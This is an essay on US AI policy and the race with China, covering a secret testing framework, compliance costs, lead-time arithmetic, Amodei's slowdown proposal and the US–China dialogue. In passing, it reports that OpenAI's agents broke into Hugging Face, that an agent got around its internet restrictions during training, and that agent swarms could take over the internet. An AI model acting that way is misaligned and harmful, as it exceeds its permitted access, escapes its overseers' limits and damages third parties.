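The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended the briefings. According to the first account, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access, and logs who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible.

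The framework's oddest feature is that it excludes open models. A developer can fix a closed model after release but can't recall published weights, so testing before release is most valuable for the models the framework leaves out. The exclusion also covers Chinese open-weight models such as K3, though their developers would have no reason to volunteer anyway.

A later Axios *Scoop* (September 2026) found that the final framework had no process for reporting incidents publicly, although the White House presented it only weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials did not let attendees at the briefing copy or photograph the document, so the companies are relying partly on memory. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Companies that missed the briefing may stay out of the framework because they know too little about it, according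 to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

Some people want a public and binding system instead. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) mentions the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. On the day Trump signed his order, OpenAI, a leading American developer, called for mandatory testing by CAISI, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Its request casts doubt on the claim that testing rules would cripple American developers. But The Decoder points out that mandatory reviews would favour large, rich companies and might shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.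 OpenAI could therefore profit from such reviews even if they slowed it down a little.

### China's AI rules

The day after the signing, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, replied directly to Trump's reason for the delay. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI rules for four years, and that it largely caught up with the United States in that time.

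China began in 2021 with rules on recommendation algorithms, which determine what an app's users see next, and then restricted deepfakes. The most important rule, issued in 2023 after ChatGPT came out, requires companies to register a generative model with the government and test it extensively before offering it to the public. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, ranging from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". Companies must screen their training data in a similar way. Newer rules require labels on AI-generated content and address psychological harm to users and the loss of jobs to AI.

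The 2023 rule slowed companies down at first. Some waited several months for permission to release a model, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Sheehan thinks the burden has since become lighter. Chinese regulators write narrow rules quickly, revise them often and leave many details to technical standards that companies help to draft. After years of meetings with developers, they also understand the technology much better than they did in 2022.

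Chinese developers were far behind when the 2023 rule took effect, and they narrowed the gap while obeying it, although their American competitors faced much lighter rules. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the China argument, that any serious regulation means falling behind.

### Are censorship rules like safety rules?

Sheehan's comparison works best for the ordinary burdens of regulation, such as registering a model, running tests and waiting for an answer. China imposes all of these, and its developers have coped. The comparison is weaker for rules that might stop a developer from releasing its model's capabilities.

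A political test mostly concerns subjects that customers don't pay for. A model that refuses to discuss the Communist Party's history can still write excellent software. A test for hacking ability is different, because finding flaws in a browser and programming well take similar skills. A developer whose model failed such a test might have to restrict one of the model's most valuable abilities or delay its release until its safeguards improved.

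The pass marks differ too. If a Chinese regulator asks 2,000 questions, a model can get 200 wrong and still pass. A safety regulator could hardly accept a model that helped with 200 of 2,000 requests to build a weapon. But the Chinese rules are more demanding in one respect, because screening the training data affects how a company builds its model, whereas Trump's order applies only to a model that is nearly finished.

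Sheehan doesn't claim that regulation caused China's progress, and his evidence can't show whether China would have advanced faster without it. The months of waiting and the companies that left the field suggest it would have, at least in 2023. Beijing apparently thought so too, since it dropped its plan for blanket licensing in order to support the industry. But the rule can't have caused China's weak position in 2023, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 months before it took effect. The companies that gave up may also have been weak competitors whose engineers and chips went to stronger ones, though nobody seems to have checked.

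Chinese developers also had American papers and models to learn from. A follower with that help can catch up despite some regulation, but the leader has nobody to copy. Sheehan's own explanation is that access to money, researchers and computing power matters far more than regulation. He adds that money and computing power have helped American companies regain some of their lead over the past year, with Mythos as the main example. If he is right, moderate rules should do little harm to the United States, which has more money and computing power than China.

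### Scott Alexander's arithmetic

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the harm from regulation. He looked at the main safety bills of 2025, which were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. Their requirements for the largest developers are roughly the same: publish a safety policy and the rules a model should follow, protect whistleblowers, test whether the model could help with mass-casualty attacks, and report dangerous results to the government.

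Two non-profit groups, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar tests. Alexander guesses that their budgets are $5 million and $15 million a year, and assumes that a company like OpenAI would pay $25 million for the same work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He allows another 1 percent for the next round of demands, which he expects to be outside audits and chips that report their location. He estimates that America has ten times China's computing power, so if safety rules added 2 percent to the cost of training, it could still train a model 9.8 times as big as China's best.

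The estimate depends heavily on the size of the training run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so $25 million of testing might have doubled the cost. The bills address this by applying only to the biggest developers. But Alexander's forecast of GPT-6's training cost is a guess, and testing would be a larger share of a cheaper run. If GPT-6 cost $2.5 billion to train, the tests alone would add 1 percent.

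Alexander sees more danger in rules on how people use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it every year for discrimination, tell the people affected and let them appeal. A company that spends billions on training can absorb the cost of a test, but a small business might decide not to use AI. If China's strength is in applying AI widely, as he believes, rules like Colorado's help it more than rules on testing do.

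He also accuses some opponents of safety rules of being inconsistent because they support selling advanced chips to China. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that chip sales could cut the American advantage in computing power to about twofold. Sacks cited the race with China when he fought safety rules, but he also supported the H200 sales.

Alexander even doubts that safety rules slow America relative to China at all. SB 53 makes developers disclose how they protect unreleased model weights, and better protection keeps Chinese spies from stealing them. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. A mild rule now might also prevent a catastrophe and the panic that would lead to severe rules.

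### Rohit Krishnan's reply

In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's points but not his conclusion. He mainly objects that a budget line measures only part of what compliance costs. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in its legal department. Krishnan thinks they slow the business by far more than 2.5 percent, because other employees have to consult them, wait for them and redo work. He concedes that Facebook presumably finds the delay worthwhile, since the lawyers also prevent expensive mistakes.

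He also describes burdens that don't appear in budgets. Young researchers may avoid a company with a lot of compliance work, and legal uncertainty makes managers cautious. Rules tend to accumulate, as he says they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after 2001. One reader who knows many AI researchers disputed the point about young researchers, replying that most AI researchers want to build AI responsibly and that many had moved to Anthropic.

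Krishnan doesn't say how large the hidden cost is, so his essay shows only that Alexander's 1 percent could be too low. That figure already includes some of this friction, since Alexander's contacts raised it tenfold to cover delay and complexity. Krishnan's Facebook example is also only an impression, because he has no measurement of how much faster the company would be without its lawyers.

Krishnan thinks speed matters most if AI begins to improve itself, the race is close and safety rules slow American developers. He thinks that combination would be a disaster, but a six-month delay might be fine if America has a durable advantage in computing power. He also doubts Alexander's claim that China isn't seriously trying to build superintelligence. Still, he grants that most current proposals don't yet seem to have the effect he fears, and he likes some of them, including pre-release tests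 and whistleblower protections. The two writers differ more about future rules than about the bills of 2025.

### From percentages to days

A percentage of training cost is easier to judge as a delay. The following sum is only an illustration. It assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, that the developer has a fixed budget, and that progress depends on compute alone. If a rule adds a share r to the cost of training, the developer can afford 1/(1 + r) as much compute as before. The time it needs to make up the loss is

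delay = 365 days × ln(1 + r) / ln 5.

With a cost of 1 percent, r is 0.01 and the delay is a little over two days.

| Added cost of training | Delay | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 1% |
| 2% | 4 to 5 days | 2% |
| 10% | 22 days | 10% |
| 20% | 41 days (about six weeks) | 19% |
| 100% | 157 days (about five months) | 74% |

The last row is Alexander's worst case, in which he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. Slower growth makes each delay somewhat longer. If compute grew fourfold a year, an added cost of 20 percent would set a developer back 48 days. Alexander cares so much about chips because, by the same formula, cutting America's advantage in computing power from tenfold to twofold would erase a full year of growth at the fivefold rate.

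These delays happen once, even if the developer pays the extra cost every year. The friction that Krishnan describes could be much worse, because it slows the research itself and so shortens the lead every year. A 20 percent loss of speed would use up a seven-month lead in just under three years, though a 1 percent loss would shorten it by less than four days a year. So whether Alexander or Krishnan is right about a rule depends on whether it adds a fixed expense or slows everyone's daily work, and by how much. Publishing a safety policy looks like a fixed expense, while having to get approval for each experiment would slow daily work.

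A 30-day hold on release belongs in neither group, because researchers can start on the next model while the government tests the finished one. If a company releases a model every three months, each one reaches users a month late and the company loses some income, but the interval between releases stays the same.

The secret framework may also slow development slightly, because it limits employees' access to a new model during the review, and developers increasingly use their newest model to help build the next. Suppose the new model makes researchers 20 percent faster than the old one did. In 30 days without it, they would do the work they could have done in 25 days with it, a loss of five days per model. That is more than the 1 percent cost in the table but still small compared with a lead of several months. The White House could avoid most of this loss by letting researchers use the model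 inside the secure environment.

### Mutually assured deregulation

The cancelled order fits a pattern that Abiri describes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The title alludes to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that a nuclear attack by either superpower would destroy both. Abiri argues that governments remove safeguards because they fear their rivals will move faster without them. In Abiri's account, each country hopes dominance will make it secure, but the leads don't last, and everyone ends up with more dangerous AI.

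Abiri argues that in the near term, weak rules make it easier for hostile states to wage information warfare. Later, they give more people the means to make biological weapons, and in the long run they make it more likely that somebody deploys a system humans can't control. All of these would hurt the United States even if an American company built the model. He thinks the policy survives because it suits technology companies, which prefer freedom to accountability, and politicians, who like a simple story about a race.

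The events of May 2026 fit Abiri's account well. After calls from Sacks and the heads of two AI companies, Trump cancelled a voluntary test and cited the lead over China as his reason. The arithmetic above also supports Abiri, because dropping a rule that causes a two-day delay saves two days. The June order fits less well, since the American government talked constantly about the race but still added a form of oversight after Mythos frightened it.

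The word "mutually" fits China less well. Sheehan shows that China has been adding AI rules since 2021, so America was not copying Chinese deregulation. Abiri's argument is stronger on the most severe risks. China's rules focus on the content that models produce for the public, and Remler found no Chinese technical paper that mentioned testing for biological risks. Each country can cite the other's weak protection against catastrophe as a reason not to strengthen its own.

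Abiri's argument that short leads make deregulation nearly worthless applies better to rules that cause short delays than to rules that cause long ones. A rule that delays developers by five months could use up most of the lead at once.

### What passed anyway

Several states have passed AI laws despite the China argument. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also passed an AI law in 2026. Unlike Trump's order, these laws are binding. The Californian and New York laws mostly require developers to disclose information and follow safety policies they write themselves. Alexander estimates that this loses developers little time.

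The Trump administration has tried to prevent states from setting their own AI rules. In December 2025 Trump issued an order on federal preemption, which means replacing state rules with federal ones, and the June order builds on it, according to Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026). A president can't repeal a state law, so unless Congress or the courts intervene, developers still have to obey the laws of California and New York.

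On 29 September Trump signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It should also have announced how it will prevent its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum standards for these controls, and they "will aim" to have independent board committees review whether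 they are keeping to the accord.

Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that their controls are to cover biological as well as cyber risks. The companies still hire their own auditors, and one that misses a deadline breaks no law. An honest auditor could find problems a developer had overlooked or chosen to ignore, but the accord gives nobody the power to stop a release. Neither the accord nor the June order limits how fast a company may train its next model, although Amodei had proposed such a limit two weeks before he signed the accord.

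## Amodei's proposal to slow down within the American lead

On 12 September 2026, seventeen days before he signed the White House accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked his industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agreed that China would overtake America if American developers delayed their work by more than their lead. But he thought they could safely accept a shorter delay, and that they should.

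Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because, he wrote, models increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

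Amodei had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks they could put the time to good use. An extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could, in his view, greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He proposed three steps:

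1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need the government's help.
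3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The size of the lead over China limits the second step. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says he would do this through restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), its version of a Chinese article, that he believes these measures would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

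### Six months out of two years

Amodei had raised the idea before the essay, in an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. He called the China argument against safety laws "absolutely correct". His solution was to lengthen America's lead with export controls and then use part of it for safety work. If America were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months making its own models safe and still be ahead. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

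In 2025 Amodei talked of a hypothetical two-year American lead, using six months of it to slow down and keeping the other eighteen. America hasn't had a measured lead that long since Chinese models became competitive. If the lead is seven months, the same share of it is less than eight weeks. In 2026 Amodei hopes for more time, an extra year or two, which is longer than most estimates of the whole lead.

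Amodei's view of the danger also changed. In 2025 he told people who wanted a pause that they first had to produce really compelling evidence that AI was dangerous. He now seems to think the Hugging Face break-in provided some.

### How long could America go at half speed?

A simple calculation shows how much time a lead can buy. It is only an illustration. Let L be the lead, in months of progress at the normal pace, and let d be the share of their speed that American developers give up. Chinese developers slow down a little as well, because they copy American models. Let c be the size of their slowdown as a share of the American one. The gap then closes by d × (1 − c) months every month, and China draws level after

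T = L / (d × (1 − c)) months.

If the United States has a seven-month lead and slows to half speed, and China copies nothing, China draws level in 7 / 0.5 = 14 months. If 40 percent of China's progress comes from copying American work (c = 40 percent), the American slowdown also cuts China's speed to 80 percent of normal. The gap then closes by only 0.3 months a month, and China draws level after about 23 months.

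| American speed | China draws level, no copying | China draws level, c = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of normal | 28 months | 47 months |
| 50% of normal | 14 months | 23 months |
| Complete halt | 7 months | 12 months |

The time America gains for safety work is the same in every row. In 14 months at half speed, American developers do seven months' work, which puts them seven months behind their old schedule. A complete halt of seven months does the same. The most time America can gain before China catches up is L / (1 − c), which is 7 months without copying and just under 12 with it. So even if China slows a good deal because it relies on copying, a seven-month lead gives America at most about a year, the low end of Amodei's "extra year or two", and only if America gives up the entire lead.

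Nobody has measured c. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress that America's 16-fold advantage in compute should put it about 13 months ahead. (Astral Codex Ten estimated that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years.) By this estimate, distillation recovers about half of those 13 months for China. ChinaTalk calls the wider benefit of following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. A follower can also buy older training data cheaply, or hear which methods worked. These figures measure how far copying has brought China, not how much China would slow if America did. They make a large c plausible but don't show that it is 40 percent. c might also rise as China got closer, because there would be less left to copy.

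If Washington stopped distillation completely, the lead might eventually grow to 13 months, but c would fall towards zero. By the same formula, America could then go at half speed for 26 months instead of 23, so on these assumptions stopping distillation would add little to the time available for a slowdown. It might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals for longer.

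Limits on compute need a separate calculation, because halving a developer's compute slows it by less than half. Each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last. If a 16-fold compute advantage (four doublings) gives a 13-month lead, giving up one doubling shortens that lead once, by a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would take away a sizable part of America's lead but probably not all of it, and that America could therefore regulate without first getting China's agreement.

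These calculations all assume that the two countries would otherwise advance at the same speed. If recursive self-improvement has made American developers twice as fast as Chinese ones, slowing to half speed would match China's pace and the gap would not close. But Chinese developers can also use their models to build better ones, as MiniMax says it does. 80,000 Hours still put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind in late 2026, so there is no clear sign yet that America is pulling away.

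### What a better estimate is worth

Suppose officials know only that the American lead is between 3 and 11 months. If China doesn't copy American work, the United States could develop AI at half speed for 6 to 22 months before China caught up. A president who refuses to risk parity has to plan for 6. If better intelligence narrowed the estimate of the lead to between 6 and 8 months, the president could plan for 12.

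Perfect knowledge of the lead would be worth even more. If the lead is equally likely to be 3, 7 or 11 months and officials can't tell which, caution limits them to a 3-month slowdown. If they always knew the true figure, they could slow down for 7 months on average. The four extra months would come entirely from better information, with no additional chips. Sometimes officials would learn that the lead was only 3 months, which would rule out a slowdown that had looked safe.

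One of the two most helpful facts would be how good each side's unreleased models are. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the public estimate of America's lead because American companies often hold back their best models, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. That would make the actual lead nine months and allow 18 months of development at half speed. But the two-month adjustment is a personal estimate, and the agencies are better placed to check the part about Chinese models.

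The other uncertainty is how much Chinese developers depend on American work. With America at half speed, China would close a seven-month lead in 14 months if none of its progress depends on American work, and in 35 months if 60 percent does. That range is wider than the one from uncertainty about the lead. Satellite images of data centres can't narrow it, because they don't show what Chinese developers train their models on.

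Officials would not have to fix the length of a slowdown in advance. They could begin, watch China's progress and speed up again if the gap became too small. This works only if they get intelligence promptly. At half speed, America loses up to half a month of its lead every month, so if Washington learns about a new Chinese model four months late, as much as two months of the lead may be gone.

### Waiting periods and training pauses

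On 30 November Amodei published a sequel outlining a law to carry out some of his plan. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly better model to improve its successors.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the rule's effect using a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project. If the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. A seven-month lead could absorb such a delay even without copying, though the lead might have shrunk to two months by the end.

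Anthropic is testing a 14-day waiting period on itself. Lifland estimates that keeping it in place throughout would delay one milestone by about two weeks and the other by about four.

Actual slowdowns have been short and partial. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped outside tests of hacking ability. After one of OpenAI's agents got around its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, the company announced a broader pause covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only once it was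 confident in additional safeguards.

The estimated American lead of six and a half months is close to earlier estimates, so there is no sign that Chinese models gained from any of this. But the measurement is too crude to detect such an effect. Even if OpenAI had stopped all work for two weeks, America would have lost at most half a month of its lead, and the error in a single model's score can be more than a month and a half. Models also take months to reach the public, so some effects might not show up until 2027.

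Pausing pretraining (the first stage of training, on vast amounts of text) may do little to delay dangerous abilities. In Lifland's model, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues postpones them by only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. If so, fears that a short pause of this kind would hand China the lead are exaggerated, but the pause would also gain almost no time for safety research. The August and September pauses were useful mainly because they let the companies repair their security before continuing.

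### How large a lead is enough?

The phrase "as large as possible" doesn't specify when America may start to slow down. Qian suspects that in practice it never will. She argues that "get ahead first" could be used indefinitely to oppose any regulation of the speed of AI development, because the fear of losing to China is more psychological than numerical.

The formula for parity gives one answer to her question if officials decide how much of the lead they want to keep:

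required lead = lead to keep + (1 − c) × time wanted for safety.

To gain 12 months and still be 3 months ahead at the end, America needs a lead of about 10 months if c is 40 percent, and 15 months if China copies nothing. To gain 24 months, it needs 17 to 27 months under the same assumptions. Anthropic has described a lead of 12 to 24 months as achievable and desirable, which falls largely within this range, but today's lead is well below it. How much lead to keep at the end is a political choice, and an anxious government can always decide it needs more.

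Qian examines six supposed Chinese advantages that make people anxious. Three are inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data) and three concern its use (commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models, and widespread adoption). She thinks most are irrelevant to progress at the frontier and many claims about them are misleading.

Some prominent researchers, such as Moonshot's chief executive, have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much, and their shortage of chips leaves researchers less freedom to experiment. These figures exclude researchers who never left China. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing share stay there to work. Qian's stronger point is that even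 a real brain drain would be too slow to matter during a slowdown of a year or two.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, though industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap electricity makes it easier to run large numbers of inefficient Chinese chips. Qian accepts this but notes that China is short of advanced chips and memory, so an American slowdown would not suddenly let China turn its spare power into compute.

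In response to the argument that a surveillance state can collect more data, Qian says that labs in both countries train their models mostly on the same Western internet, since only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese and platforms such as WeChat block outside data collectors. Raw data also matters less than it used to. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 67 percent of their compute for pretraining in early 2024 and will use only 7 percent for it by late 2026. It expects the share for post-training, the later stage that relies on specialised examples and exercises, to rise from 5 to 55 percent over the same period. Chinese companies still buy much of this specialised material.

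The three advantages in using AI are harder to dismiss. People who worry about them often accept that China is behind at the frontier, but fear that America's only advantage is its frontier lead and that a slowdown would give it away. Showing that widespread adoption doesn't improve a country's best model doesn't address this fear. Whether it is justified depends on how much the frontier lead is worth.

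Amodei's sequel answers the China argument only briefly. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that America has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. To hold China back, he supports the three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment that congressional leaders attached to the defence bill. thezvi agrees and thinks the effective lead is even larger than Amodei does, partly because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up.

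Lifland thinks that making the risk of superintelligence very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than any realistic American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate with Beijing. If negotiations failed, he would resume research and go as slowly as possible without losing to China, which is close to what Amodei proposes to do from the start.

The Institute for Progress puts more emphasis on preparation. Its list, published as Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, includes extending the American lead to gain bargaining power and time to manage risks, improving the government's understanding of automated AI research, and speeding up development of the technology for verifying agreements. These steps would be useful whether the right lead turns out to be six months or twenty. The government could not sensibly decide when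 to slow down without a better understanding of automated research, because the companies currently know far more than it does about how fast their research is speeding up.

### What is a lead worth?

Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he writes that Chinese developers would run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". He adds that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

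Bauschard finds this too vague. A country can lead in hacking, robotics, autonomous weapons or scientific discovery without leading in all of them. He wants to know whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and will survive the next release. China would have a serious advantage if its AI could disable American weapons in an attack that American AI could not detect, but not if its AI only placed one spot higher in a general ranking.

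Bauschard's point that factories and logistics matter too is also a reason for America to keep its lead in models, because China is strong in manufacturing. If two countries have equally good models and one has far more factories, the models may be more useful to that country. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as roughly to accept AI that is a year or two behind and put it into robots, drones and missiles faster than America does. On that view, a lead in models partly makes up for American weakness elsewhere, and losing it would hurt America more than Bauschard suggests.

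Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself in the essay by warning that AI may escape human control but then treating it as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China. This criticism is unfair, since the passage Bauschard quotes begins with the danger that Chinese developers will lose control. The passage's claim that American companies are carefully preventing this danger is weaker, because a failure at one of them prompted the essay. Amodei also acknowledges similar but less severe incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

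A very large lead might also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might attack Taiwan or American interests, or sabotage American AI, if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI and wanted to act before their advantage became permanent. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's missile submarines or enable a missile defence to stop every missile, so that the enemy's nuclear weapons no longer deterred anyone. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

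They add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides may judge the balance of power differently and both expect to win a war. If so, better estimates would make war less likely and restraint safer, provided that both governments had them. The argument also counts against keeping the lead "as large as possible". A one-year lead might allow a useful slowdown, while a five-year lead might frighten Beijing into doing something desperate, but nobody knows how large a lead would be dangerous.

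### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind supported the essay, and OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators. Trump rejected the proposal within days, insisting that America was leading China and would continue to do so. By Amodei's reasoning, that lead would allow America to slow down, but Trump did not explain how far ahead it would have to be. Some commentators sided with Trump, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

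Others distrust Amodei himself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the criticism of commercial racing but doesn't want Amodei in charge of the remedy. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that slows every company equally tends to preserve their ranking, which benefits the leader. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage", which is unlikely to reassure people who share this suspicion. In the sequel, however, Amodei says that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, and he asks for binding laws and government testing. Self-imposed promises do seem to weaken in practice. According to thezvi, the labs have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

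Chinese state media described the essay as an attempt to contain China. China Daily wrote that one of the essay's aims was "to blunt China's AI advance" and compared the plan to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper also claimed that American attempts to block Chinese AI had failed. It did not entirely dismiss the dangers of AI, and Chinese standards authorities have warned that AI may go beyond human control.

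The charge that the proposal is meant to contain China is partly right, because Amodei openly wants to slow China down. But that doesn't mean his concern for safety is a pretext. A company that only wanted to hold back its Chinese competitors could have asked for tighter export controls, as Anthropic had done for years, without proposing legal limits on its own research.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Sputnik, makes a more difficult objection. He finds it contradictory to say that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while trying to cut off China's chip supply and widen the gap. The two aims are compatible in theory, since a country falling behind may have more reason to accept a deal. But the export controls that would give America time to slow down also give Beijing a reason to think any agreement would keep it in second place.

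## The US–China dialogue on superintelligence and the problem of verification

Two weeks after Amodei published his essay, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the dangers of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The announcement followed Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. It included no plan to slow AI development. If the two governments ever agreed to one, each would have to verify that the other was complying, which is harder for AI than it was for missiles.

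### What the two governments announced

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that Beijing published almost the same sentences a day later, with "AI" in place of "SI". Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue isn't limited to systems that exceed human ability.

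| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Human control (Shenzhen, November) | Humans must take part in major military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |

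Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term, "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China neither confirmed nor denied this. The wording could matter, because an official who took it literally could argue that no incident so far has involved a superintelligence.

AI was a small part of the visit. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reproduces the official Chinese list, in which AI comes after trade and drug enforcement and just before the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. The two militaries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

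The American side quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The day after the visit, Trump said America was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

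Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had negotiated the channel, described a fuller agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in control of the technology. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

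Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trade and chips took up much of the attention in their hour together, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xinhua reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

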